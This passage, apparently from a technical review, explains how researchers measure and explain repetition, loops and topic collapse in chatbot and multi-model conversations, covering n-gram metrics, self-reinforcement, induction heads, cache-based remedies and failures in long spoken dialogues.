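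Names and agreed wording cause larger errors. Each mention of "the Department of Veterans Affairs" in a later turn adds two old 4-grams. If a user asks for one word to be changed in the middle of a 200-word letter, and the chatbot returns the corrected letter, 193 of its 197 4-grams are old, so a correct answer scores 0.98. Code revisions cause the same problem. Researchers can remove quotations and code before counting, or ignore any 4-gram that the user has also written. Both steps can miss real repetition, because a chatbot can get stuck on a quotation or on the user's words.

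### Reading the two scores together

Repetition can be high within turns, across turns, both, or neither. In the table, seq-rep-4 measures repetition within a turn, and the cross-turn score compares each reply with the same speaker's earlier replies. The second example comes from a competitive dialogue printed by Pandey and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Within-turn | Cross-turn | Example | Scores |
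|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | "How have you been sleeping?", then "Could your sister take one evening a week?" | 0 and 0 |
| Low | High | A negotiator sends the same two sentences every turn, ending in "I have a great deal for you" | 0 and 1.00 |
| High | Low | "You are doing your best. You are not alone", 20 times, with neither sentence used before | 0.95 and 0 |
| High | High | The same loop again in the next reply | 0.95 and 1.00 |

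Within-turn counts miss the negotiator's repetition, while cross-turn counts miss the first loop, which needs attention sooner because the reply is already useless to the reader.

These combinations apply to single replies, and averages can hide them. If half the conversations in a group contain fresh loops and the other half contain copied but otherwise normal replies, both average scores will be high even though no reply has both faults. A scatter plot of the two scores, with one point per reply, would show the two groups.

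### CORE, a single score for whole dialogues

CORE, short for Conversational Robustness Evaluation, combines three properties of a dialogue or a set of dialogues into one number between 0 and 1. Higher values mean more variety. The formula multiplies three factors:

CORE = mode entropy × (1 − R)ᵅ × (1 − S)ᵝ

Mode entropy measures how evenly the dialogue is spread over different kinds of content. The method sorts the text into clusters, or modes, and calculates the entropy of their shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of cluster i. Dividing by the largest possible entropy puts the result between 0 and 1. With four possible clusters, an even split gives 1, a split of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% gives 0.68, and a dialogue with everything in one cluster gives 0.

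R is the share of n-grams that occur more than once. As printed, the formula counts every occurrence of a repeated n-gram, including the first, so it gives higher values than seq-rep-n on the same text. S is semantic stagnation, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of consecutive messages. Because the speakers alternate, S compares each model's messages with its partner's, so a model that repeats itself could still have a low S if its partner says something different.

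The exponents α and β come from Zipf's law, which describes how steeply word frequencies fall from the most common word downwards, and Heaps' law, which describes how quickly new vocabulary appears as a text gets longer. Pandey and colleagues fit both laws to the generated dialogues and got averages of about 2 for α and 0.6 for β. With these exponents, CORE is 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.58, or about 0.10, when the mode entropy is 0.7, half the n-grams are repeated and the average similarity is 0.6.

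Fitting the exponents to the dialogues makes comparisons less reliable. The average α was 2.03 in cooperative dialogues and 1.90 in neutral ones. If half the n-grams repeat in both, the repetition factor is 0.24 for cooperative dialogues and 0.27 for neutral ones, a difference of about 10% even though R is the same. Repetitive text also tends to have a steeper Zipf curve, so the formula partly penalises repetition twice.

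Pandey and colleagues ran all 64 ordered pairings of eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including raw models never trained as assistants. Each pairing had 30 ten-turn dialogues in each of three settings. Average CORE was 0.25 for casual conversation, 0.16 for solving a puzzle together and 0.15 for a negotiation. The score clearly separates the worst dialogues from the good ones. The Star Wars dialogue scored 0.02 and the "great deal" dialogue 0.004, while a pleasant exchange about homemade cat toys scored 0.53.

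The combined score is much less useful for finding out what went wrong. Any factor close to zero makes the product small, so a score of 0.004 could come from copied sentences, a single subject or two partners who agree too much. Puzzle solvers have good reason to stay on one subject and reuse its vocabulary, so their low average may partly reflect the task.

Pooling the text loses more information. The n-gram count combines both speakers, so it can't distinguish echoing from self-repetition. It also ignores order, so a dialogue that loops from the third turn can score the same as one that fails only at the end. When the calculation covers all 30 dialogues, a greeting that appears once in each counts as repeated, although no participant would have read it twice. Such repetition across dialogues is closer to mode collapse than to degenerate repetition. Pandey and colleagues plot CORE over time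 and find no clear trend, but each point on the time axis is a separate dialogue rather than a turn, so the result doesn't rule out degradation in later turns.

### The partner affects the score

A chatbot's repetition rate also depends on the person or program it is talking to. In *PersonaScienceBench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work through 200 scientific tasks with simulated researchers of different backgrounds and habits. Only the simulator received the researcher's profile, so the agent had to pick up the researcher's preferences from the conversation. The tasks and grading stayed the same.

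The self-repetition rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly doubled depending on the simulated user's profile. It was 8.03% with an engineer who liked detailed, concrete explanations, 13.50% when the simulator had no profile, and 15.94% with a finance specialist whose style was formal and indirect.

The measure is looser than 4-gram overlap, so its percentages are not comparable with cross-turn 4-gram scores. It slides a window of six words over each message and counts a match if at least three words agree, position by position, with any window in the agent's earlier messages. "The results of the test are" matches "the mean of the two is", because "the", "of" and "the" fall in the same places. Wu and colleagues chose this definition from a grid of 27 while exploring the data, and their confidence intervals don't account for that choice.

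Language may account for some of the difference between partners. The engineer's profile has Russian as its primary language, and the finance specialist's has Spanish. Russian nouns and adjectives change their endings with their role in the sentence, so a repeated phrase is less likely to match word for word. Message length is a less likely explanation, because the agent wrote about 600 more tokens per task with the engineer than with no profile, and more text should have raised the score. A researcher who changed partners halfway through an experiment would see the score change even if the model stayed the same, whether the engineer made the agent less repetitive or only made its repetition harder to count.

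The same problem affects comparisons between models. Across 23 model configurations, self-repetition ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5 mini to 37.6% for Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, but each model also played the researcher it was talking to, so the partner changed along with the agent. Herbster and colleagues avoid this problem in their steering comparison by using the same unsteered model as the user for every method.

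## Why repetition feeds on itself

A language model's output becomes part of its input, so using a phrase once can make the model more likely to use it again. Suppose a chatbot writes "You are not alone" and later writes "You are" again. The context now contains an earlier "You are" followed by "not alone", so the model gives "not" a higher probability than it did the first time. If the model repeats the whole phrase, the context contains two copies, and a third becomes even more likely. Researchers call this feedback self-reinforcement.

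Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, regardless of length or whether the phrase came from human writing or random sampling. They proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, as a better way to decode.

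Small increases in token probability matter because a sentence has many tokens. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.80, sampling reproduces the whole sentence only 11% of the time. At 0.95 the figure is 60%, and at 0.99 it is 90%, which would give about nine more copies on average even if the probability rose no further. Greedy decoding can repeat a sentence at much lower probabilities because it always picks the most likely token, even if that token's probability is only 0.30.

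### Measuring the rise and training against it

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the feedback by repeating sentences 100 times each, feeding the result to a model with 750 million parameters, and recording the probability of every token in every copy. They used 1,000 sentences each from books, Wikipedia and a generator of random words. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With more copies, the average probability rose almost continuously until it levelled off.

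When sentences were repeated, those with a higher initial probability rose in probability faster and reached a higher level. Greedy decoding favours such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so readily.

These probability measurements cover only whole sentences. For single words and short phrases, Xu, Liu and colleagues counted how often generated text repeated them back to back. The counts show how common such repeats are, but not whether they reinforce themselves. The evidence that repeated phrases reinforce themselves comes mainly from the earlier work on GPT-2.

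The DITTO training method fills the context with copies of one sentence and trains the model to give each token half the probability it had in the previous copy. A token that starts at 0.40 should fall to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 over the next three copies. The other half of the training mix is ordinary text, so that the model can still repeat names and set phrases.

In greedy continuations of 100 words, DITTO cut seq-rep-4 from 44.2% to 22.0% and the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5% to 2.9%. It also slightly improved the model's predictions of real text. But 22% is still twenty times the 1.1% found in human text, probably because the training penalised copies of whole sentences but not shorter loops.

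In a side experiment, Xu, Liu and colleagues limited the artificial loops to 150 tokens. The retrained model resisted short loops, but in longer ones the probability of another copy gradually rose again. A model that has learned to avoid repetition in short texts may therefore still repeat itself late in a long chat.

Training on examples of loops also reduces looping in newer models. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) adapted small models to read scanned documents and used looping transcriptions as examples of what not to write. The rate of loops fell by up to 87.6%. Transcription has a single right answer, so the size of that improvement may not carry over to chat.

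### Why models learn to copy

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that self-reinforcement is a by-product of the repetition in ordinary text. They sorted the contents of five datasets by how often word pairs recurred, divided each dataset into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. The more repetitive the training text, the more repetitive the output, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

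The correlation could reflect other differences between the parts, so Li and colleagues also intervened during training by randomly hiding repeated n-grams from the model's attention, the mechanism that lets it use earlier tokens. On Wikipedia text, seq-rep-4 under greedy decoding fell from 32.6% to 2.1%. Hiding the same number of random tokens lowered it only to 22.7%, so most of the effect came from hiding the repeats.

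The change also made the model clearly worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3. In normal writing, earlier words help predict later ones. An article about generals will probably mention generals again, and when Li and colleagues hid the earlier mentions of such topic words from an ordinary model, it predicted the later ones less well. Hiding earlier uses of grammatical words such as "the" made little difference. Training therefore encourages a model to expect earlier words to recur, and it loops when that expectation becomes too strong.

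The experiment doesn't quite prove that the data are the root cause. Hiding repeats leaves the training text unchanged but stops the model from being trained to copy, so the result equally fits an explanation based on the model's internal mechanisms. The two explanations are compatible, since the model has to learn those mechanisms from its training data.

Li and colleagues also tested DITTO and found a much smaller reduction, from 32.6% to 28.3%, though with a different model and different prompts. DITTO's effect therefore seems to depend on the set-up.

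The same link with training data may explain why modern assistants loop less than base models. Without further training, Llama-2-7B had a seq-rep-4 of 38.5% under greedy decoding. Training it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered this to 8.9%, while training it on a more repetitive set built from Wikipedia lowered it only to 36.8%. The two sets also differ in content and style, so repetition may not account for the whole gap. Increasing model size helps less. In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and only slowly after that.

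Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, found that models learn simple repetitive patterns faster than other patterns, so the way models learn matters as well as the text they are trained on.

The other qualification comes from *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), which compared 17 existing models on an artificial task. Each model was given only the last two tokens and always output the most probable next one, and the test measured how often it got stuck on a single token. Pythia-160M got stuck from 43% of random starting points and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%, although they are similar in size and were trained on the same text, so size and training text alone don't determine the outcome. But the test involves no normal writing, and in four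 of six models the effect disappeared when they were given 16 tokens, so it can't overturn the results of the training experiments.

### Heads that copy and a cache that keeps the copies

A model's attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. Some of them, called induction heads, complete patterns. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a text that contains "The cat sat" and later returns to "The cat". The head matches the new "cat" with the old one, attends to the word that followed it, and makes "sat" more probable. A loop needs this step. With ten copies of a sentence in the context, ten earlier positions point to the same next word, which fits the steady rise in probability.

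Removing induction heads would also weaken a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes them as crucial for that ability. They seem to cause repetition when they dominate the output and suppress the contributions of other heads. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports this theory under the name "induction head toxicity".

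Induction heads probably don't explain every loop. The survey describes another mechanism that appears very early in training, in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. This collapse can sustain a loop even when the prompt contains no pattern to copy. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) studied neurons that drive repetition. In Gemma-2B, some of these neurons were in the same layers as the induction heads, but in a Pythia model and a Llama model, the layers didn't match well.

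*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what keeps a loop going once it has started, and finds that some attention heads lock onto a short stretch at the end of the text. The models it analyses encode position by the distance between tokens, so if a text repeats every 14 tokens, each head receives almost the same pattern as it did 14 tokens earlier and produces almost the same result.

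Repeated text sustains the loop because it stays available to the model's attention heads. The software caches what the heads computed for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute it again, and each pass through the loop adds another near-identical set of entries. An ordinary cache only saves work, since recomputing the entries would give essentially the same output.

LoopGuard, a method for stopping loops, also tests whether repeated text in the cache sustains them. It monitors the output for falling variety, high compressibility and long runs of very confident predictions. When these signs persist, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache and keeps the beginning of the prompt, a small sample of older text and some recent text. On prompts designed to cause loops, LoopGuard reduced the share of runs in which Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B looped from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%.

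A comparison of deletion rules shows that simply having less text in the cache isn't enough:

| Deletion rule | Runs that looped | Deletions per run | Deletions that came early |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | – |
| Always on | 79.8% | 12.5 | 57.6% |
| Confidence signal only | 35.4% | 7.6 | 21.2% |
| Full LoopGuard | 1.3% | 4.8 | 1.7% |

This is good evidence that the repeated text sustains the loop. It is weaker evidence about the role of the heads, because the intervention changed the cache, not the heads. A stricter test would disable the heads that had locked on and leave the text in place. LoopGuard also intervened almost five times per run, so deleting the copies ended a loop without removing the tendency to start another.

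The scoring was also somewhat generous, because a run counted as a loop only if it continued almost to the limit of 2,500 tokens. A run that looped for a while and then stopped could pass. Variety did recover, however, as the share of distinct tokens rose from about 10% to about 50%. Both models are very small, and Xu, Wu and colleagues found that larger models went longer before looping.

### Changing two tokens at the start

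If repeated text sustains a loop, preventing the first repeat should often prevent the loop. Lee and colleagues tested this on an unpruned Llama model. They generated 1,000 texts and found where the dominant phrase began to recur in each degenerate one. They changed only the first two tokens from that point, choosing from the model's two most probable candidates, and had the model regenerate the rest.

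The share of degenerate texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding. The greedy result is more convincing because greedy decoding always produces the same continuation from the same text, so every loop would have returned without the change. With sampling, a second draw would have avoided some loops by luck, and only a comparison with texts redrawn without the change could show how many.

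Two plausible tokens were thus enough to avoid about three in five greedy loops, which suggests that many loops begin where two continuations are almost equally likely. The other texts still looped, so the surrounding context must also have favoured repetition. The method can't prevent loops in live use, because the start of a loop can be found only after the loop has appeared.

Lee and colleagues separate the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it:

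P(degenerate) ≤ R × ρᴸ

The probability that a text becomes degenerate is at most Rρ^L, where R is the probability of entering a loop, ρ is the highest probability of staying in it at each token, and L is the number of tokens the loop must last for the text to count as degenerate. Small changes in ρ have a large effect. If R is 20% and L is 60, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the bound from 10.9% to 0.9%, while halving R would only halve it. The formula assumes that each text enters a loop at most once, but a text that leaves a loop and falls back in has more chances to become degenerate.

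The onset experiment mostly tests how loops start, because the new tokens redirect the text before a loop has formed. LoopGuard comes closer to testing how loops persist, since it acts on loops already under way.

### Repeating an answer without copying it

A model that draws every answer afresh from a fixed distribution q can repeat itself with no feedback at all, because two answers match with probability Σq². *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* adds that this probability can't be lower than e^(−H), where H = −Σ q ln q is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the possible answers. The proof takes two lines:

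Σq² = E[q(Y)], where Y is an answer drawn from q

ln E[q(Y)] ≥ E[ln q(Y)] = −H, and therefore Σq² ≥ e^(−H)

The second line uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

Suppose one answer has a probability of 70% and three others have 10% each. The entropy is 0.94, so the bound guarantees a match at least 39% of the time. The actual figure is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01, or 52%. If all four answers were equally likely, the bound and the actual figure would both be 25%.

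Training that concentrates probability on one answer can make a model repetitive. After reinforcement learning on single-turn maths problems, a small Qwen model gave the same wrong answer five times in a row in about 70% of the cases it failed, even though the user kept asking it to try again. If the answers were independent and all problems were alike, the most likely answer would need a probability of about 93% to produce that result. But the model could see its earlier answers, so copying may have contributed.

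The bound applies to complete answers and is informative only for short ones. A 300-token reply with an entropy of 0.5 per token has a total entropy of 150, and e^(−150) is practically zero, so the bound guarantees nothing about long replies.

It doesn't cover phrase loops either, because it assumes that q never changes, and in a loop each copy alters the probabilities for the next one. Removing the earlier replies from the context would help to distinguish a model that has a narrow range of answers from one that is copying itself. The first would keep giving the same answer, while the second would have nothing to copy.

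### Bad text breeds bad text

In a conversation, a phrase used in one reply can become more likely in the next, because earlier replies stay in the context. The copies are further apart than in the artificial loops, with user messages between them, so the rise in probability measured there doesn't directly apply. Induction heads can still match text at a distance, though. Every reply also begins after the same marker for the assistant's turn, which induction heads can match, and this could be one reason chatbots reuse their openings.

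A study of fiction shows how strongly earlier text can affect what follows. For an art installation described in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct continue Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* from its own output. The model wrote about 150 tokens at a time, and another language model judged each passage clean or degenerate. Degenerate passages included those with repetition or garbled language, but also those that departed from the story or in which the model began to talk like an assistant.

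To measure the effect of the context, Wei and colleagues collected sequences of ten passages with zero to ten degenerate ones, using 200 sequences at each level. They had the model add one more passage to each sequence without steering. The new passage was clean 82% of the time after ten clean passages and 28% of the time after ten degenerate ones.

Ordinary continuity may explain part of that drop. If earlier passages have moved the story to a snowfield with new characters, a sensible continuation stays there, but the judge still marks it as a departure from Conrad. The result therefore shows that several kinds of fault persist, but it doesn't measure how much repetition alone causes more repetition.

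The installation also needed the prose to move between calm and storm, and Wei and colleagues compared four ways of writing it:

| Method | How it controls the storm | Degenerate passages |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | No control | 50% |
| Prompting | The prompt describes the sea for each passage | 44% |
| Static steering | The model writes one steered passage at a time | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | A probe picks the best match from eight steered passages | 58% |

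Steering made the text worse, and static steering increased incoherent language the most. But half the passages were degenerate even without steering, so much of the decline came from the model continuing its own output. Every condition used a repetition penalty, which didn't prevent the degeneration.

Regenerating bad passages before they entered the context worked better than steering the model away from them. In contexts that already contained degenerate passages, regenerating any continuation that a probe flagged raised the share of clean continuations by 14.6 percentage points. Constant steering away from degenerate text raised it by 1.8 points, which could be chance. Regenerating helped least, by 5.3 points, when the context was full of incoherent language, the category that includes repetition.

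In the *Typhoon* experiment, one small model wrote stories with nobody replying. In a chat, a user's message may break the pattern by bringing in new text, or strengthen it by repeating the chatbot's words. Steering can set off loops in chat too, as in the ten-turn conversations of Herbster and colleagues, but the *Typhoon* figures can't be used to predict how often.

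## Long conversations without steering

Models loop even without steering or a hostile prompt. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, generated 256,000 texts with 16 openly available models and found degenerate repetition in 6.8% of them. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek's models and 10.3% for Qwen models. At these rates, a batch of 40 unsteered texts should include about four loops if it comes from Qwen models and fewer than one if it comes from DeepSeek's.

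However, each text began with one of 36 short openings that had no topic, such as "Actually," or only punctuation. Kwon and Zou also left out the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, so the models just continued the opening for up to 4,096 tokens. When the template was included, models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted. The 6.8% rate therefore applies to long texts with no task and no reader, and the rate in ordinary chats is probably much lower.

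A text counted as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeats filled at least 5% of the text. This rule misses loops in which a number or a word changes on each pass, so the true rate under these prompts is somewhat higher.

Over 96% of the loops ran until the token limit, and many started late. Qwen's loops began after 6,314 characters on average, or roughly 1,500 tokens, and DeepSeek's after 2,972 characters. Stopping every text at 500 tokens would have missed many of them, so a base rate applies only to texts of the length at which it was measured. The repeated phrase averaged 186 characters, or about 30 words, and the 32-word windows used to detect loops in speech are too short to contain a phrase of that length twice.

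The content of the loops varied between model families. Llama repeated invitations to follow someone on social media, and in one text the links led to real personal accounts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models often repeated empty code blocks. About 27% of the degenerate texts from both GPT-OSS and Qwen contained polite phrases such as "let me know". In one GPT-OSS loop, the model wished someone a fantastic day, thanked itself and repeated the wish. An exchange of courtesies like this has no natural end when two chatbots talk to each other, because both always answer.

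### Models talking to models

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (December 2025) describes 50 unsteered conversations between Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (13 billion). Both were base models, not trained as assistants. Each conversation began with a sentence from a novel, a news article, Wikipedia, a scientific paper or GPT-4o, and ran for 25 turns, with each model writing one message per turn. The researchers read the transcripts and found that 35 of the 50 conversations fell into repetition.

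One exchange began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list of places. The sentences in the list all followed the pattern "I like to go to the local pharmacy", with only the place changing. N-gram counts would only partly detect this loop, because seq-rep-4 can't exceed 0.5 when one word in eight changes.

The researchers also tried to detect convergence automatically by checking whether the distance between consecutive messages stayed below a cutoff for three steps. Embeddings gave a clearer signal than word or n-gram overlap. The researchers chose the cutoffs by comparing them with runs they had already hand-labelled, so the rule still needs testing on new conversations.

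The set-up probably encouraged repetition. Each message stopped after 50 tokens, about 37 words, often in the middle of a sentence that the other model then completed. Each model also saw only the other's latest message, so once that message was nothing but a list, the next model had nothing else to continue. The exchanges were closer to two people taking turns to write one text than to a conversation, so 70% isn't a realistic rate for chatbots. Some of the 15 exchanges that didn't loop changed subject abruptly instead, for example to computer code.

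*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (June 2026) covers newer models trained as assistants. The models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one speaker in favour and one against. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models. The researchers computed an embedding for every reply, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared where the debates ended.

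They describe each model's typical end point as an attractor, a region that its conversations settle into whatever the topic. Their main score for this is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own replies. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, which the researchers take as a sign of separate regions. But the score can be rewritten as

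score = (D² + W₁ + W₂) / W₁

where D is the distance between the centres of the two groups, W₁ is the model's own spread and W₂ is the other model's. The result is above 1 for any data, and two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2. The plots are better evidence. They show debates that start close together and move apart by model, including when both speakers had a neutral role. In selected debates that the researchers repeated three times, the models returned to similar regions.

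When different models debated, they became more alike, but some changed more than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. A model can settle into a style without repeating text, and an n-gram count would score the conversation as healthy because the sentences are new each time.

The best-known attractor appears in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report that accompanied the model's release. When two copies of the model talked to each other, they repeatedly reached a state that Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude in more than 90% of the conversations, and then to exchanges of symbols with a drastically reduced vocabulary.

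A repetition count would probably rise in the final stage, when the copies were using few different words. They had stopped conversing normally long before then, so the count would give a late warning. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied slightly more warmly than the other had, but this behavior is still poorly understood.

### New words on the same subjects

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, ran much longer conversations and measured vocabulary separately from meaning. They put three copies of a model together with no task and told them they existed in an infinite space without rules. Each copy could see the recent messages and a selection of older ones. For the main experiment, they ran three 1,000-round conversations with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Further tests, most of them 200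 rounds, brought the total to ten models.

Kong and colleagues divided the runs into blocks of ten rounds. They counted the different words each run had used so far and, to track meaning, measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the embedding of each block and that of the first. In what they call semantic collapse, the vocabulary kept growing while the distance soon levelled off, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds.

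A growing vocabulary proves little by itself, because a running total of different words can never fall. Kong and colleagues therefore calculated how many different words would appear if the models drew words at random with the same overall frequencies. After 500 rounds, the models had used 3,572 different words on average, slightly more than the expected 3,382. In the last 200 rounds, they introduced 0.70 new words per 100, twice the expected rate. By this standard, the vocabulary was healthy, although new words were much rarer than at the start.

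The distance also needs a baseline, because long blocks of text tend to have similar embeddings. Kong and colleagues gave four models six questions from Reddit and compared 20,000 tokens of each conversation with the same amount of human discussion. In windows of 200 tokens, the average distance from the start was 0.507 for the human discussions and 0.367 for the models. The Reddit threads had more participants, but adjusting for that reduced the gap only from 0.140 to 0.126.

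This is good evidence that the models covered less ground than people. The evidence that their range kept shrinking, as the word "collapse" suggests, is more mixed. The Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell only from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, showed a larger change, with the effective number of topics in a block falling from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. The conversations seem to have been narrow from early on and then become somewhat narrower.

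The embeddings seem reliable enough for ordinary text. Two other language models rated the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without access to the distances. Their ratings fell as the distance rose, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.72.

Kong and colleagues also found that 92% of the words common early on were still in use at the end of 200 rounds, compared with 17% of the rare ones. They interpret this as a loss of rare vocabulary. However, rare words are more likely than common ones to be missing from the final rounds even if word frequencies haven't changed, so the gap alone doesn't show a loss.

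All four models that Kong and colleagues compared shifted from making statements to asking questions, but GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached while the other three became warmer. This fits the idea that each model has its own attractor.

The evidence on repetition metrics is indirect because the vocabulary measure counts single words. A model could keep adding new words while reusing its phrases, which a 4-gram count might detect. But a model that paraphrases the same few ideas shares few 4-grams with its earlier text, so n-gram counts could show as little sign of repetition as the vocabulary measure did.

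### Thirteen attempted remedies

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change to make the conversations range more widely, usually with three runs per model. They measured how far each run moved from its starting point and how much the runs differed from each other. The table lists the changes whose effects were statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Remedy | Distance from the start | Difference between runs |
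|---|---|---|
| Temperatures from 0 to 2.0 instead of 0.9 | Lower in one of four models | Lower in two of four |
| Replies of up to 1,500 tokens instead of 200 | No reliable change | Lower in three of four |
| No long-term memory | No reliable change | Lower |
| A more varied selection of memories | No reliable change | Lower in two of four |
| Other prompts and personas | Lower in two of four | Lower in all four |
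| Three different models together | No reliable change | Lower |
| Models altered to refuse less | No reliable change | Lower in one of two |
| Steering against sycophancy | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Decoding that avoids recent content | No reliable change | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning for variety | No reliable change after the early rounds | Higher, but the text became nonsense |
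| One, five or ten copies instead of three | No reliable change | Lower at some sizes in all four |
| Other software for running the conversation | No reliable change | Lower in three of five |
| Unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds | No reliable change | No reliable change |

No remedy reliably broadened the conversations while keeping them readable, but with only three runs per condition, the tests could have missed a moderate benefit. Prompting the models to avoid earlier topics raised the average distance from the start by 0.02 to 0.09 in all four models, but none of these increases was reliable. Running Phi-4 in AutoGen, a program that coordinates several models, raised it by 0.20, which was just short of reliable.

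Some of the results help narrow down the cause. Steering reduced a measure of sycophancy in Llama-3-8B by 58% without widening the conversations, so eagerness to agree is unlikely to be the main explanation. A single copy that continued its own text also levelled off, so the effect doesn't depend on having several speakers. Kong and colleagues think that models return to whatever already dominates the context, a form of self-reinforcement. They found attention heads in Llama-3-8B that favoured continuations seen earlier in the conversation. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't disable the heads to see whether the conversations widened.

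The decoding method made a model avoid tokens that would bring its reply closer to recent messages. The vocabulary grew, but the conversation's average distance from its start fell from 0.144 to 0.110. The fall within runs wasn't reliable, but there was no sign of an improvement. Avoiding recent wording, and even recent meaning, wasn't enough to move the conversation further from where it started.

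The measures diverged even more at high temperature. Raising Phi-4's temperature from 0 to 2.0 produced about 36 times as many different words, but much of the text was a jumble of fragments. The embedding distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, presumably because jumbled texts have similar embeddings. A 4-gram count would find almost no repetition in such unreadable text.

Kong and colleagues trained Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving away from what the copies had already said. The text degenerated into nonsense, which in one run consisted largely of variations on "next step" in English and Chinese. Each run produced different nonsense, so the difference between runs, as measured by embeddings, rose. A simple count of the vocabulary revealed the failure, because it stopped growing early.

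### Repetition, silence and gibberish in speech

Kim and colleagues tested whether five models that listen while they speak could sustain a long conversation. They played each model one side of 40 recorded human conversations for up to an hour. They also ran 40 live sessions of up to 20 minutes with a chatbot that answered in a synthetic voice.

The models failed in three ways, by repeating themselves, falling silent or producing gibberish. Kim and colleagues defined prolonged silence as two consecutive minutes with fewer than three words in each. To detect gibberish, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify whether the transcript of each minute was mostly uninterpretable. Its classifications matched the majority of eight human listeners on 36 of 40 clips, and in the other four it missed gibberish that the listeners heard.

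The table shows how many of the 40 recorded conversations led to each failure, with the average time of onset in the affected runs.

| Model | Repetition | Silence | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 26 (19.6 min) | 40 (9.0 min) | 40 (13.3 min) |
| PersonaPlex | 36 (10.3 min) | 34 (8.2 min) | 40 (12.9 min) |
| BayLing-Duplex | 22 (2.2 min) | 40 (6.8 min) | 36 (4.2 min) |
| Lychee-FD | 15 (2.4 min) | 0 | 12 (5.2 min) |
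| Raon-SpeechChat | 0 | 14 (3.2 min) | 1 (3.0 min) |

The last three models keep the whole conversation in their context and have to stop when it is full, after about 17.5, 10.9 and 5 minutes respectively. Their lower counts therefore don't show that they are more stable than Moshi and PersonaPlex, which discard old material and can run indefinitely.

In the live sessions, Moshi produced gibberish in all 40 conversations but met the rule for repetition in only five, so a repetition count alone would have missed 35 of the failures. Silence is even harder for such a count to detect. A minute without words contains no n-grams, and a program that scores it as zero would record it as free of repetition.

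The count also missed some repetition that listeners could hear. Kim and colleagues calculated it from the text that the models produce alongside their speech. When they transcribed the recorded audio instead, all 40 Moshi runs met the rule, up from 26. The speech recogniser may have added some repeats when the audio was garbled, so the true number could be lower than 40.

Perplexity doesn't solve the problem either. Gibberish such as "of many of of of of a of" had lower perplexity than ordinary greetings, because short repeated fragments are easy to predict.

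Kim and colleagues traced the failures to different causes. Moshi and PersonaPlex keep about four minutes of conversation in their cache. In the training code the researchers could check, each stretch of speech starts with an empty cache, so the first entry is always present. In a long conversation, the software eventually discards that entry, and the model has to run without it, which never happened in training.

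To test this explanation, they changed how much conversation the cache could hold. Silence began when the conversation reached about 1.6 times the length of the cache, and gibberish began at about 2.7 times. Repetition showed no clear relationship with cache length. They then kept a single early entry in the cache and let the rest slide out as usual. Keeping the first entry prevented gibberish in all 30 runs, while keeping any other entry they tried failed to prevent it at least once.

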